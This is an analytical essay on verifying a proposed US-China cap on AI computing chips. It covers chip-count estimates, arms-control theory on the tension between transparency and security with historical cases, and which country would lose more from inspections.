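Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement. The first three layers mostly produce evidence about chips that inspectors already know of, and none of the technical versions is ready for use against a capable state. The other three layers are available now and can reveal an undeclared site, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective they are. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

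A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. Baker and colleagues conclude that an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching forbidden work on declared chips but only a 30% chance of finding undeclared ones, a cheating state would use undeclared chips and face a 30% risk of being caught. That is slightly less than the 32% needed for deterrence in Gan's model, and extra cameras in declared data centers would not raise that risk.

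### What Washington can count in China

Published figures for China's share of compute differ widely. The supercomputer data from March 2025 put China's share of the clusters it covered at about 15%, while the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China are 5.5% of Epoch's total. The figures differ partly because the first covers a sample of large clusters by location and the second covers chips by owner. The second figure would also be higher if any of the 15.7 million chips traced to companies are Chinese-owned.

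Domestic production is the largest part of China's supply that Washington cannot check through friendly companies. Chan (2026) told the House committee that, by the market research firm IDC's estimate, Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, with about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips. If both succeeded, China would add more chips in one year than the total Epoch AI attributed to it.

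Chinese chip companies hope to increase output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) to 100,000 within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report cited by Chan, who was cautious about whether they could do it. Without ASML's most advanced machines, their factories have to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which raises costs and ruins more chips. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers would still have to guess what share of the chips worked, and output would be half as large if that share were 30% instead of 60%.

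If actual production in 2026 was between half and all of what the two companies planned, and every chip was as powerful as Huawei's 910C (about 0.76 of an H100), China would have made between 470,000 and 950,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves a hidden margin of almost half a million for a single year, and it would recur each year that inspectors stayed out of the factories.

Chan listed smuggling and rented computing abroad among the likely reasons that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones, but he gave no total for either. Production records limit how many chips could have been smuggled. The world total already includes every Nvidia chip that leaves a factory, so a smuggled one must now be either among the chips without a known owner or on the books of a company that no longer has it. If the second group is small, smuggled chips cannot number much more than the million or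 so that nobody can trace. Estimates of how many of that million are in China depend almost entirely on the analyst's assumptions, and a careful analyst could defend anything from a small fraction to most of them.

The United States has an advantage in this kind of accounting. TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers are in the United States or in places with close ties to it, so Washington can ask for records that show how many foreign-made chips could have reached China. It has no similar access to Chinese factories. As China replaces Nvidia's chips with its own, American estimates will therefore become less accurate unless inspectors can enter those factories. Their accuracy would fall faster if China learned to make the most advanced chip-printing machines. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, according to a Reuters report that Chan cited, though commercial use is probably years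 away.

### What Beijing can count in America

Beijing can learn a great deal about American compute from public sources. Listed companies publish their spending, so Chan could tell Congress that Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Epoch AI confirmed the details of large data centers from building permits, company documents and satellite images, and Chinese analysts can use the same documents. Some Chinese companies also disclose their plans. Alibaba, for example, has announced more than $53 billion of AI investment over three years. But outsiders can check American announcements against many more independent records than Chinese ones.

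Even with good records, an estimate of such a large stock can be off by many chips. If Chinese analysts could estimate 15 million American chips to within 5%, they could be off by as many as 750,000, two thirds of the total that Epoch AI attributed to China. That error would matter mainly to a planner who worried about a dangerous threshold rather than the ratio between the two countries' stocks.

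Government programs are the hardest part of American compute for China to count. The purchase records that might expose a classified program belong to American companies and agencies, and China has no right to see them. Dodge and Hochberg assume that American law would prevent the United States from cheating, but a Chinese official cannot use American courts to look inside an intelligence agency's data center. Satellites would probably show a large new building but not who uses it.

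American companies also own and rent data centers in other countries. Even if Washington agreed to inspections there, China would need the consent of those countries. Baker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem for any agreement, since a country outside it could misuse its own chips or rent them to a member. A bilateral quota would be much harder to negotiate if every host country had to join, but leaving them out would give both sides good reason for suspicion.

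China's intelligence services could make up for some of this, because many suppliers, customers and employees know where some American chips went. Little is publicly known about how well Chinese agencies can count these chips. If they do it well, Beijing's private estimate of h_A may be lower than any calculated from open sources, and China would need less from inspectors than its negotiators say in public.

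### What only inspection could add

Without inspectors, each government could probably rule out a very large secret data center and keep a rough count of the other's commercial purchases. Washington could also estimate the maximum number of foreign-made chips that China might have. Neither could confirm what a suspicious building contained, and Washington could not confirm how many chips Chinese factories made.

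A rough calculation shows how inspections might change the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Suppose the quotas are 15 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3 million for China, a ratio of five to one. Without inspections, an American planner assumes that China has all of the million untraced chips and that its factories could be secretly making another 470,000 a year. With inspections, the planner assumes that factory output is known and that checks of purchase records have traced 90% of the million. Both cases assume that no chips wear out.

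| Case | China's hidden margin | Worst-case ratio for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, at signing | 1.0 million | 3.8 to 1 |
| No inspection, after three years | 2.4 million | 2.8 to 1 |
| Inspection, after three years | 0.1 million | 4.8 to 1 |

The first two cases are deliberately pessimistic, since a state would struggle to keep that many chips secret. The growth between them matters more, because without access to Chinese factories, the American planner's uncertainty increases every year.

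Inspections of declared data centers would help mainly by letting each side subtract the chips found there from its estimate of the other's total, since a chip in a declared data center cannot also be at a secret site. Challenge inspections, in which one side names a place and asks to see inside it, would settle suspicions raised by satellite images or informants. China would have no other way to check an American building that it suspected of holding undeclared chips.

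## The conflict between transparency and security in arms control

If inspectors could enter any building that a rival named, states could hide almost no compute above their quotas. Governments have refused such access for most of the history of arms control, often when an agreement would have saved both sides a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections good enough to expose cheating usually also reveal information that would help the other side in a war.

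The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. Coe and Vaynman argue that two rivals who arm against each other could often reach the same result by negotiating, and save the money. The usual explanation for why rivals don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explains too little, because a state that intends to comply can end that fear by letting its rival inspect its forces. If states rarely do so, inspection must have some disadvantage for them.

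### A model of arming and monitoring

In their model, two states dispute something that they can divide. B may arm, and A watches B. (Here the letters no longer stand for the leading and the weaker state.) Each round goes as follows:

1. A either attacks B or offers it a share. "Attack" covers anything costly that A might do to protect its position, from an invasion to sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
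2. B opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly pay to arm. Each attempt has a small chance of success, and a success becomes known at once and lets B demand a larger share.
4. If the attempt fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to if B is open.

The important premise is that when B is open, A learns about more than B's arming. Inspectors may recruit informants, find targets for air strikes or notice weaknesses in B's forces. Opening up therefore never improves B's prospects in a conflict and may worsen them. Without a deal, B stays closed and arms. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because an open B would do worse in a fight and so get worse offers, not because it wants to hide its arming, which A takes for granted anyway.

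In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives it a larger share in return. B will comply only if the deal meets a transparency requirement:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt to arm, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and k is the cost of an attempt. S is what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict, G is how much better off B would be armed than punished, and δ is the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. The left side is the most that A can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. If A's satellites and spies make τ high enough, the states can have a deal without inspectors.

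If they don't, B has to open up, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. The sum of A's payoff from attacking an open B and B's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming must not exceed the total value in dispute. Otherwise no division could give each state as much as it would get by breaking the deal.

An example with invented numbers shows how the needs for transparency and security can conflict. Suppose the dispute is worth 1 per round, or 10 in total with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. A conflict now would leave A with 6.5 and B with 3, and destroy the remaining 0.5. Once armed, B could expect 7. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and succeeds one time in ten, and without B's help A would notice 10% of failed attempts. Inspection lowers B's expected payoff from a conflict by as much as it raises A's.

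| What A gains in a conflict from each ten-point rise in detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 34% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 26% |

When A's gain from inspection is 0.2, no deal is possible, because enough inspection to deter B would teach A so much that A would rather use the knowledge than keep its word. Both states would still prefer a deal to a conflict, but A cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learn. The level of detection needed to deter B also rises with A's gain, because A offers B less for complying when its own prospects in a conflict are better.

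If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible without perfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman show that this holds even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, since A would have the same disadvantage without a deal. The result depends on their assumption that B can do little arming in a single round, before A can notice. If one large delivery of chips could change the balance, the time A had to respond would still matter.

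The appendix also covers the case in which both states can arm and both can monitor each other, which is closer to a compute agreement. A deal must then give each state at least what it could get by cheating or by attacking its rival, and the total must be large enough to cover both shares. If inspection is only mildly dangerous for both states, a deal exists. If it is too dangerous for either one, no deal exists, even if the other faces little danger. The United States' willingness to admit inspectors would therefore not be enough if China thought the same inspections were too dangerous for itself.

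### What makes inspection dangerous

The danger depends partly on what the treaty limits, because things that are small, quick to make or easy to confuse with permitted goods require more intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on building that material into weapons. The material is produced slowly in a few large plants, but building a weapon is a small job that could be done on any of many military bases, so inspectors enforcing the second ban would have to visit those bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fits this pattern, since it put reactors and centrifuge plants under comprehensive monitoring but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

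How much a country gives away through transparency also depends on who owns the sites and what else is there. A country with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to private firms with no security role, gives away little that rivals could not already find out, while a country whose army both owns the sites and protects the regime gives away much more.

A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance much less when each side already has a hundred. Similarly, hidden chips matter less under a larger compute quota.

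### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to check whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American intelligence could not check this alone. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear program before the war and most of its biological program for years afterwards, and outsiders found out only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Yet Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended.

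Inspection was dangerous for Saddam because the United States was also trying to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, so inspectors who examined them would learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and guarding Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam's senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Top American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, while some intelligence analysts suggested Iraq might also be protecting the regime.

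Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspectors, and that the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspections is strong. But their conclusion about the war also assumes that Washington would have left him in power once it was sure he had no weapons, which is harder to believe because it was supporting plots against him. Their main evidence that thorough inspection was practical is imperfect because it comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, when Saddam's government could no longer turn it away.

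The Iraq case also weakens the argument for having a neutral body carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying. The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, but the CIA still infiltrated the inspections. Chinese negotiators could cite this if anyone proposed an international inspectorate for compute.

### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited large warships but did not provide for inspections. Shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies might miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but an excess that small hardly mattered.

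The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made commercial aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies at short notice. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied officials had done in Germany after the First World War, and France insisted on inspection. Britain refused, largely because its forces were weak. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno Treaty, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French how little the guarantee was worth. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

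The interwar case supports the theory better than Iraq does, because the same powers in the same years agreed on the weapons that spies could count but failed to agree on those that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also considered an alternative explanation, that the powers were trying to limit offensive weapons. They found little sign of this in the conference records, where each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

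### Satellites and inspectors in the Cold War

In 1951 the CIA studied what a mutual inspection of armed forces would reveal. It concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for Moscow to hide things but would expose more American secrets. It recommended limits on inspection, although it knew of no other way to ensure Soviet compliance. It expected the United States to benefit more from stray information in general, because Soviet society was so closed, but thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research.

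Moscow had similar worries, dating back to its secrecy of the 1950s. A 1963 American paper concluded that Soviet leaders mainly feared that inspectors would collect targets for a first strike. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica, where it had no forces to hide, so it did not object to inspection simply on principle.

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels, with extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately did not want the inspections either, since they might reveal how American warheads got past defenses. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. American satellites photographed Soviet missile silos whether or not a treaty existed, so a treaty that relied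 on them exposed nothing new. The negotiators also set limits that satellites could check, counting silos and submarines instead of the missiles inside them.

Satellites probably explain only part of why the Soviet Union accepted a cap in 1972 after refusing a freeze in 1964. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, although their quality and coverage had improved by 1972. The Soviet Union was far behind in 1964, and a freeze would have locked it into second place, but by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. The sequence also fits a simpler explanation, that the weaker state refused a cap until it had caught up.

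As long as the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited silos, neither needed inspectors. Smaller missiles on trucks changed this, because crews could move them at night and satellites would lose track of them. In talks on medium-range missiles between 1980 and 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials gradually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections either. They nicknamed it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a Kellogg's cereal factory. At one point the CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

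A narrower system solved much of the problem in the second round, from 1985 to 1987. The INF Treaty let each side permanently monitor the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had identical first stages. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart without opening the canister. The Soviets still complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than the agreement allowed. The treaty also allowed inspections of existing stocks, missile destruction and closed sites, as well as short-notice visits. The inspections ended in 2001.

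Attitudes in Moscow had also changed. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions there. The political leaders overruled him because they had come to think that military secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. Some accounts suggest that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, welcomed inspection as a way to monitor his own generals. Akhromeev had more to lose from foreign inspectors than Gorbachev did, so the danger of inspection depends partly on whose secrets are at stake.

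START extended on-site inspection to long-range weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design. They also monitored the gates of a factory that made mobile missiles. New START ended this permanent monitoring and allowed at most eighteen inspections a year.

### Other explanations for the rarity of arms control

Earlier scholars of verification, such as Krass, mostly blamed domestic politics, including hawks who considered no treaty verifiable enough. Coe and Vaynman answer that if inspection were harmless, governments could simply give the hawks all the inspection they asked for. This argument holds only for hawks who really want verification. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and look bad, and in those cases the danger of inspection was a convenient excuse.

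The argument from relative power is harder to dismiss. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. In their model, A can compensate B for staying unarmed with a larger share of whatever they dispute. In practice, A may struggle to find a concession valuable enough to make up for permanent inferiority. The 1964 freeze offered Moscow no such concession, and if Salib is right about permanent second place, Beijing would want a very large one.

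Coe and Vaynman's theory can explain treaties with little or no verification when states had little reason to cheat, as with the Moscow Treaty of 2002. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is harder to explain. Germ weapons are small, and their production closely resembles legitimate research. Governments signed anyway, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret program. Even after the program came to light, the United States opposed stronger inspections in the 1990s, mainly to protect its own biodefense work, which fits the theory well. But the theory can explain the original signatures only if governments thought the temptation to cheat was low, and that kind of assumption could explain almost any treaty after the fact.

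The three cases also do not show how often the problem occurs. The arms races in them account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much spending the danger of inspection caused. Coe and Vaynman claim only that this danger explains a substantial portion of arms control failures. Their evidence establishes that it was a serious obstacle in several major negotiations, which is reason enough to plan for it in negotiations about compute.

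### Whether new technology helps monitoring or spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks how new monitoring tools would change the balance. Her answer depends on three things:

- Unilateral monitoring: how much a state can learn through its national technical means.
- Demonstrable control: whether the inspecting state can limit what a tool collects, and prove that it has done so.
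- Concealment: how well the inspected state can hide things. Agreements become harder if a tool helps it hide violations, and easier if it only helps it protect unrelated secrets.

Control over what a human inspector learns is fairly hard to demonstrate. The host can choose the inspector's route and confiscate the notes, but nobody can check what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is better because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. Vaynman writes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and that each side quietly accepted this.

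She rates small satellites highest. They add to what states can see from outside, and a government can use commercial images to accuse a rival publicly without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. Drones would help with spying, but few states would let them in because a drone can easily stray from its agreed route. 3D printing could make weapons easier to build in secret, but the printers' digital records could also help a state prove what it had made.

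AI does worst at easing this conflict. It can search satellite images much faster than people can, which helps unilateral monitoring. But a state that admits an AI-equipped inspector cannot tell which harmless-looking details the system might combine into something useful, and the inspecting state would have to reveal its own technology to reassure its rival. Vaynman also thought AI could help cheats by fooling image-recognition software or producing fake satellite pictures. AI systems have become much better at drawing conclusions from scattered data since her 2021 assessment, so the worry about inspectors is now more serious. She suggests that rivals might trust an AI inspection tool more if their experts built it together.

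Her account of satellites also bears on the objection that a state its rivals already watch closely has little left to lose from inspection. If satellites have already located a military base, listing it in a treaty reveals nothing new. The address and size of a large American data center are also public, but inspecting what happens inside could reveal secrets. Inspectors who only confirmed the site's location would do its owner almost no harm, but they would also tell Beijing little it did not already know.

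### Where AI compute falls

Political scientists rate dual-use technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. A treaty needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, but inspection does more damage when integration is high, because inspectors come close to many other secrets.

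Arms control is hardest for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs, but nuclear plants are isolated from most other activities, so states could accept intrusive inspection of them. Ships have many uses, but battleships are easy to tell from freighters, and the naval treaties did not rely on inspectors. By the late 1970s, satellites were both widely used and hard to classify as military or civilian. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it, and American and Soviet negotiators repeatedly failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons.

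AI seems to belong in the same group. As Dodge and Hochberg argued, an inventory of hardware does not reveal its uses, and companies, hospitals and armies all use the same hardware. A treaty that banned only military AI would therefore need very intrusive inspections in the places where they do the most harm.

A compute quota avoids part of this difficulty because it counts chips whatever their use. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote on the interwar period. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell civilian from military ones. Spies alone might then have been enough to check compliance, but civilians would have lost all their vehicles. A quota is a milder bargain, since it limits civilian compute without abolishing it. Coe and Vaynman leave such bargains out of their model and call for more research on them.

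Under a quota, inspectors would mainly have to tell AI chips from other chips, which is moderately easy overall. It is fairly easy at the few factories that make the most powerful AI chips. It is harder for graphics cards built for video games, many of which can also run AI models, and for chips already in small data centers.

Compute ranks high on the integration scale, though it is physically more concentrated than trucks or aircraft. A single cloud data center may serve banks, hospitals and government agencies, so one visit could bring inspectors close to the secrets of hundreds of organizations. Counting chips at the factory gate would reveal much less about how anyone uses them.

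A compute quota looks more like the treaties on warships and aircraft than the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. States have managed to limit technologies like warships and aircraft when they could count them from outside or restrict what inspectors saw. The comparison would weaken if dangerous AI came to need only small clusters, which inspectors would have to search for in ordinary buildings, or if armed forces did more of their work in data centers that companies also use.

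## Which side loses more from compute inspections

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why inspection can be dangerous, but not which of two unequal states it endangers more. For compute, that depends heavily on what inspectors may check. Counting chips mostly exposes things China has reason to hide, such as how few good chips it has and where it got them. Checking what the chips are doing mostly exposes American secrets, because American companies have the best models. A quota can be verified mostly by counting chips, so its inspections would probably hurt China more. American officials might disagree, and they have refused inspections before, partly because they thought the United States had the most to lose.

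### What inspectors could learn

A declaration would list the location of every site with AI chips, and military planners could use the list to choose targets for missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks. The list would add little about the largest data centers, which satellites already show, but it would also include sites too small to recognize in satellite images. A visit could show which rooms hold the power and cooling equipment that the rest of the site depends on.

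A state that learned its rival's total number of chips would know how far ahead or behind it was, and its negotiators could judge how badly the rival needs an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the defense website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers a deal under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He thinks monitors checking chip inventories and the links between chips could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its compute and where its bottlenecks are.

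Export-control officials would care most about chip quality and factory yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work). If inspectors found that only 30% of a Chinese factory's advanced chips worked, Washington would know that its limits on chipmaking machines were effective, and perhaps which production step to restrict next. If 60% worked, it might tighten the limits. Inspectors who only counted finished chips leaving the factory would not learn the yield. But they would probably also ask how many wafers went in, to make sure that no chips were leaving uncounted, and they could then estimate the yield.

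The same officials would also be interested in supply routes. A serial number could lead investigators through sales records to a chip's first buyer, and from there to whoever diverted it. An American rule called General Prohibition 10 bars anyone who knows that a controlled chip was involved in a violation from any transaction involving that chip, according to Yao Xu and Li Chenyao in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). Service companies are liable as well as users, so a Chinese data center that declared smuggled chips could lose the firms that maintain it.

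A rival's intelligence agencies would want to know about military workloads. One cluster may serve commercial customers, spies and the armed forces, so records of its use could show which sites support national security work. Even records that leave out the content of the work could help them. Daley points out that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is, and that a rival could combine these patterns with satellite images and records of power consumption and hiring. The rival could also store the data and reanalyze it years later with better AI.

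Model weights are the most valuable thing in a data center. A rival that copied them could run the model at once, without using the chips or time that training took. A quota would increase this saving, because the rival could not simply buy more chips. Training methods are less immediately useful, but they would let a rival's engineers skip experiments that had failed elsewhere and help with every later model. AI companies would be the main users of both, and their governments would benefit through them.

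An inspector counting chips does not need to see model weights or training records. The remaining danger is that an inspector in the server room could plant a device, so both states would insist on escorts.

### Why China might lose more

An accurate count would replace a wide range of estimates with one number, and China's would probably be embarrassingly low. Washington might then see no need to hurry into an agreement or offer much for one. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, has described nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities as too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term. But a low number could also help Beijing. It would support a request for a larger quota, and it might calm Americans who suspect a secret program. Those who think China pleads weakness to win easier terms would at least have a figure to check.

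The danger to China's supply routes is harder to dispute, because Washington already has the laws and officials to act on what inspections revealed. Yao and Li cite press reports about Megaspeed, a company founded in 2023 that bought Nvidia chips through Malaysian subsidiaries, installed them in local data centers and rented the computing power to foreign customers. Inspections that covered compute rented abroad would expose such arrangements in time for Washington to shut them down. Beijing could do much less with a list of American suppliers, since American companies buy their chips openly.

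China's system also starts out more closed. In 1951 the CIA expected the United States to gain more than the Soviet Union from stray information because the Soviet system was more closed. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argued similarly that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, factory visits should be even more valuable.

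Having fewer sites makes each one matter more. Suppose the United States has 100 large data centers and China has 20 of the same size. Losing ten sites in an attack would destroy a tenth of American compute or half of China's. If each side could inspect ten sites a year, American inspectors would see half of China's sites, while Chinese inspectors would see a tenth of America's. Chinese scholars already worry that a United States unwilling to accept a Chinese ability to retaliate might strike first with nuclear weapons, according to Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. A list of data centers would not make such a strike likely, but Chinese planners who share this worry would be wary of handing one over. China could make each site matter less by spreading its quota over more buildings, though this would be less efficient.

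### Why the United States might lose more

An August 2026 article from Fudan University acknowledged that Chinese models still trail the best American ones, so a Chinese inspector who saw an American training method would probably learn more than an American inspector in China. In Gan's model, the weaker state at first advances mostly by absorbing the leader's ideas. If inspections helped China absorb more American ideas, China would have better models and could catch up sooner after breaking the agreement, both of which would hurt the United States. Deterring a breach would then take more monitoring, which might leak more ideas.

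American officials would not assume good faith either, and would expect any Chinese inspection team to include people looking for more than chips. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

Private companies own most of the American secrets at risk. If Anthropic's methods leaked, Anthropic would bear the loss while the whole country got the benefit of the treaty, so it would have good reason to lobby against intrusive inspections. Chinese companies have less to fear from an inspector copying their model weights. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes how Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, which anyone can already download and modify. But published weights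 reveal little about the data and experiments behind them, and Chinese companies may publish less if they catch up.

Daley describes another loss besides stolen technology. If a large enough lead in AI would give a state a lasting and decisive advantage, the weaker state could learn from monitoring that its rival was about to gain one, even if inspectors learned nothing else. The leader would have no reason to give the weaker state that warning. Better technical protection for secrets cannot fix this, because the whole purpose of the deal is to provide the warning. The problem matters less for a quota, though, since a government that expected to win outright would probably refuse the cap as well as the inspectors.

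Inspections create a serious risk that weights and methods will be stolen mainly if inspectors check how companies use their chips. Chinese spies also have easier ways to get them than joining an inspection team that American guards follow everywhere. Hackers can try every day, and companies hire each other's engineers. American negotiators could avoid most of the danger by limiting inspectors to counting chips, but they would have to persuade the companies that the limit would hold.

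### The American rejection of biological weapons inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention had no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, with declarations of relevant facilities and visits to some of them. After six and a half years they had a 218-page draft. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept it, even with changes. The United States also rejected further efforts to negotiate such an agreement (Rissanen 2001, *United States Rejects Protocol*), and the talks collapsed.

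*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Washington File, 2001), the full text of Mahley's speech, shows how industrial secrets affected the decision. He said that a biotechnology plant's overall capacity reveals the size of its market and its potential profit, and that the ordinary layout of its equipment can be the source of its advantage, so a visitor could learn a trade secret just by looking around. The draft let companies shield sensitive things from view, but Mahley thought inspectors might still infer them from what remained visible. He also feared that a company that used these protections heavily would look guilty and could clear itself only by giving up the secrets.

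Chip factories have the same problem, because information about their capacity and layout is valuable too. A manager who covered half the machines before a visit would probably make the inspectors more suspicious.

The other delegations shared the American worry to varying degrees. Mahley quoted one that called confidential business information "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and wanted all references to it deleted. Some also wanted members to end their separate export controls once the protocol took effect, a demand he refused outright. Beijing would probably ask for similar terms in a compute agreement, and the American companies with the most to lose would ask for the opposite.

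Industrial secrets were only part of the case. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefense program of any participant, and so had "more national security equities directly at risk". He also argued that inspections would not work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and he said that even the most intrusive visits physically possible would not produce useful or complete information. If he was right that inspections would not work, Washington would have had reason to refuse them even without company secrets to protect.

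Shortly before the rejection, an American expert named Leonard told a congressional hearing that completing the protocol would serve American interests and security despite its imperfections (International Information Programs, 2001). Looking back, Daley blames the rejection on both ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls, and the difficulty of telling a weapons plant from a brewery or a vaccine factory.

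The episode is good evidence that a technological leader may refuse inspection and cite industrial secrets as a reason, but weaker evidence that Washington would refuse to let inspectors count chips. In the same speech, Mahley contrasted biology with chemistry. Only a limited number of recognizable plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, so the Chemical Weapons Convention could require governments to declare all of them and allow regular inspections of each. The United States accepted that system, although the plants also made commercial products. Even fewer factories make advanced chips. Data centers are more numerous and hold more varied secrets, so American companies would have more reason to object to inspections there.

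### The marginal cost of inspection

A State Department spokesman defended the rejection by saying the protocol added "nothing new to our verification capabilities" while carrying significant risks (U.S. State Department, 2001). He was weighing what inspections would add against what they would put at risk, and the same reasoning applies to each kind of secret. The added harm to a state from an inspection comes from what its rival learns beyond what the rival already knew from spies, satellites and public records.

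A simple estimate of a state's loss from inspections is the harm it would suffer if its rival knew everything about a subject, multiplied by the increase in the share of that subject the rival knows. The figures below are invented, and both states have identical inspection rights.

| Subject | State under inspection | Harm if the rival knew everything | Rival knows before | Rival knows after | Marginal cost |
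|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers and supply | United States | 40 | 80% | 90% | 4 |
| Chip numbers and supply | China | 40 | 50% | 90% | 16 |
| Training methods | United States | 80 | 30% | 60% | 24 |
| Training methods | China | 20 | 70% | 80% | 2 |

If inspectors only count chips and trace their supply, China loses four times as much as the United States. Full exposure would hurt both equally, so the gap comes entirely from how much each side knew beforehand. If inspectors also check training records, the United States loses more, with its loss rising to 28 and China's to 18.

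The counting inspections also benefit Washington more than Beijing. They raise Washington's knowledge of Chinese chips by 40 percentage points but Beijing's knowledge of American chips by only 10. Beijing therefore has grounds to reject equal inspection rights as unfair, even if both sides followed them perfectly.

These results depend on what each rival would do with the information. If Washington promised not to prosecute past smuggling or cut off the chips that China declared, China might lose 20 instead of 40 from full exposure, and its marginal loss from counting would fall from 16 to 8. The American result also depends on how much China has already stolen. If Chinese spies already knew 60% of American training methods, the United States would lose nothing from inspections that left the total at 60%. Washington cannot know the figure, and officials who assume their secrets are safe will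 overestimate the loss from inspections.

The multiplication also assumes that harm grows in proportion to what a rival learns, which is not always true. Nine tenths of a training recipe may be useless without the last step, so an inspector who revealed only that step to a rival that had the rest could do great damage. A rival that already has a good estimate of chip totals, however, gains little from an exact number.

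The first full count of a state's chips reveals the most, and later visits mostly confirm it. Training methods keep changing, so each inspection of them could be as damaging as the last. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.

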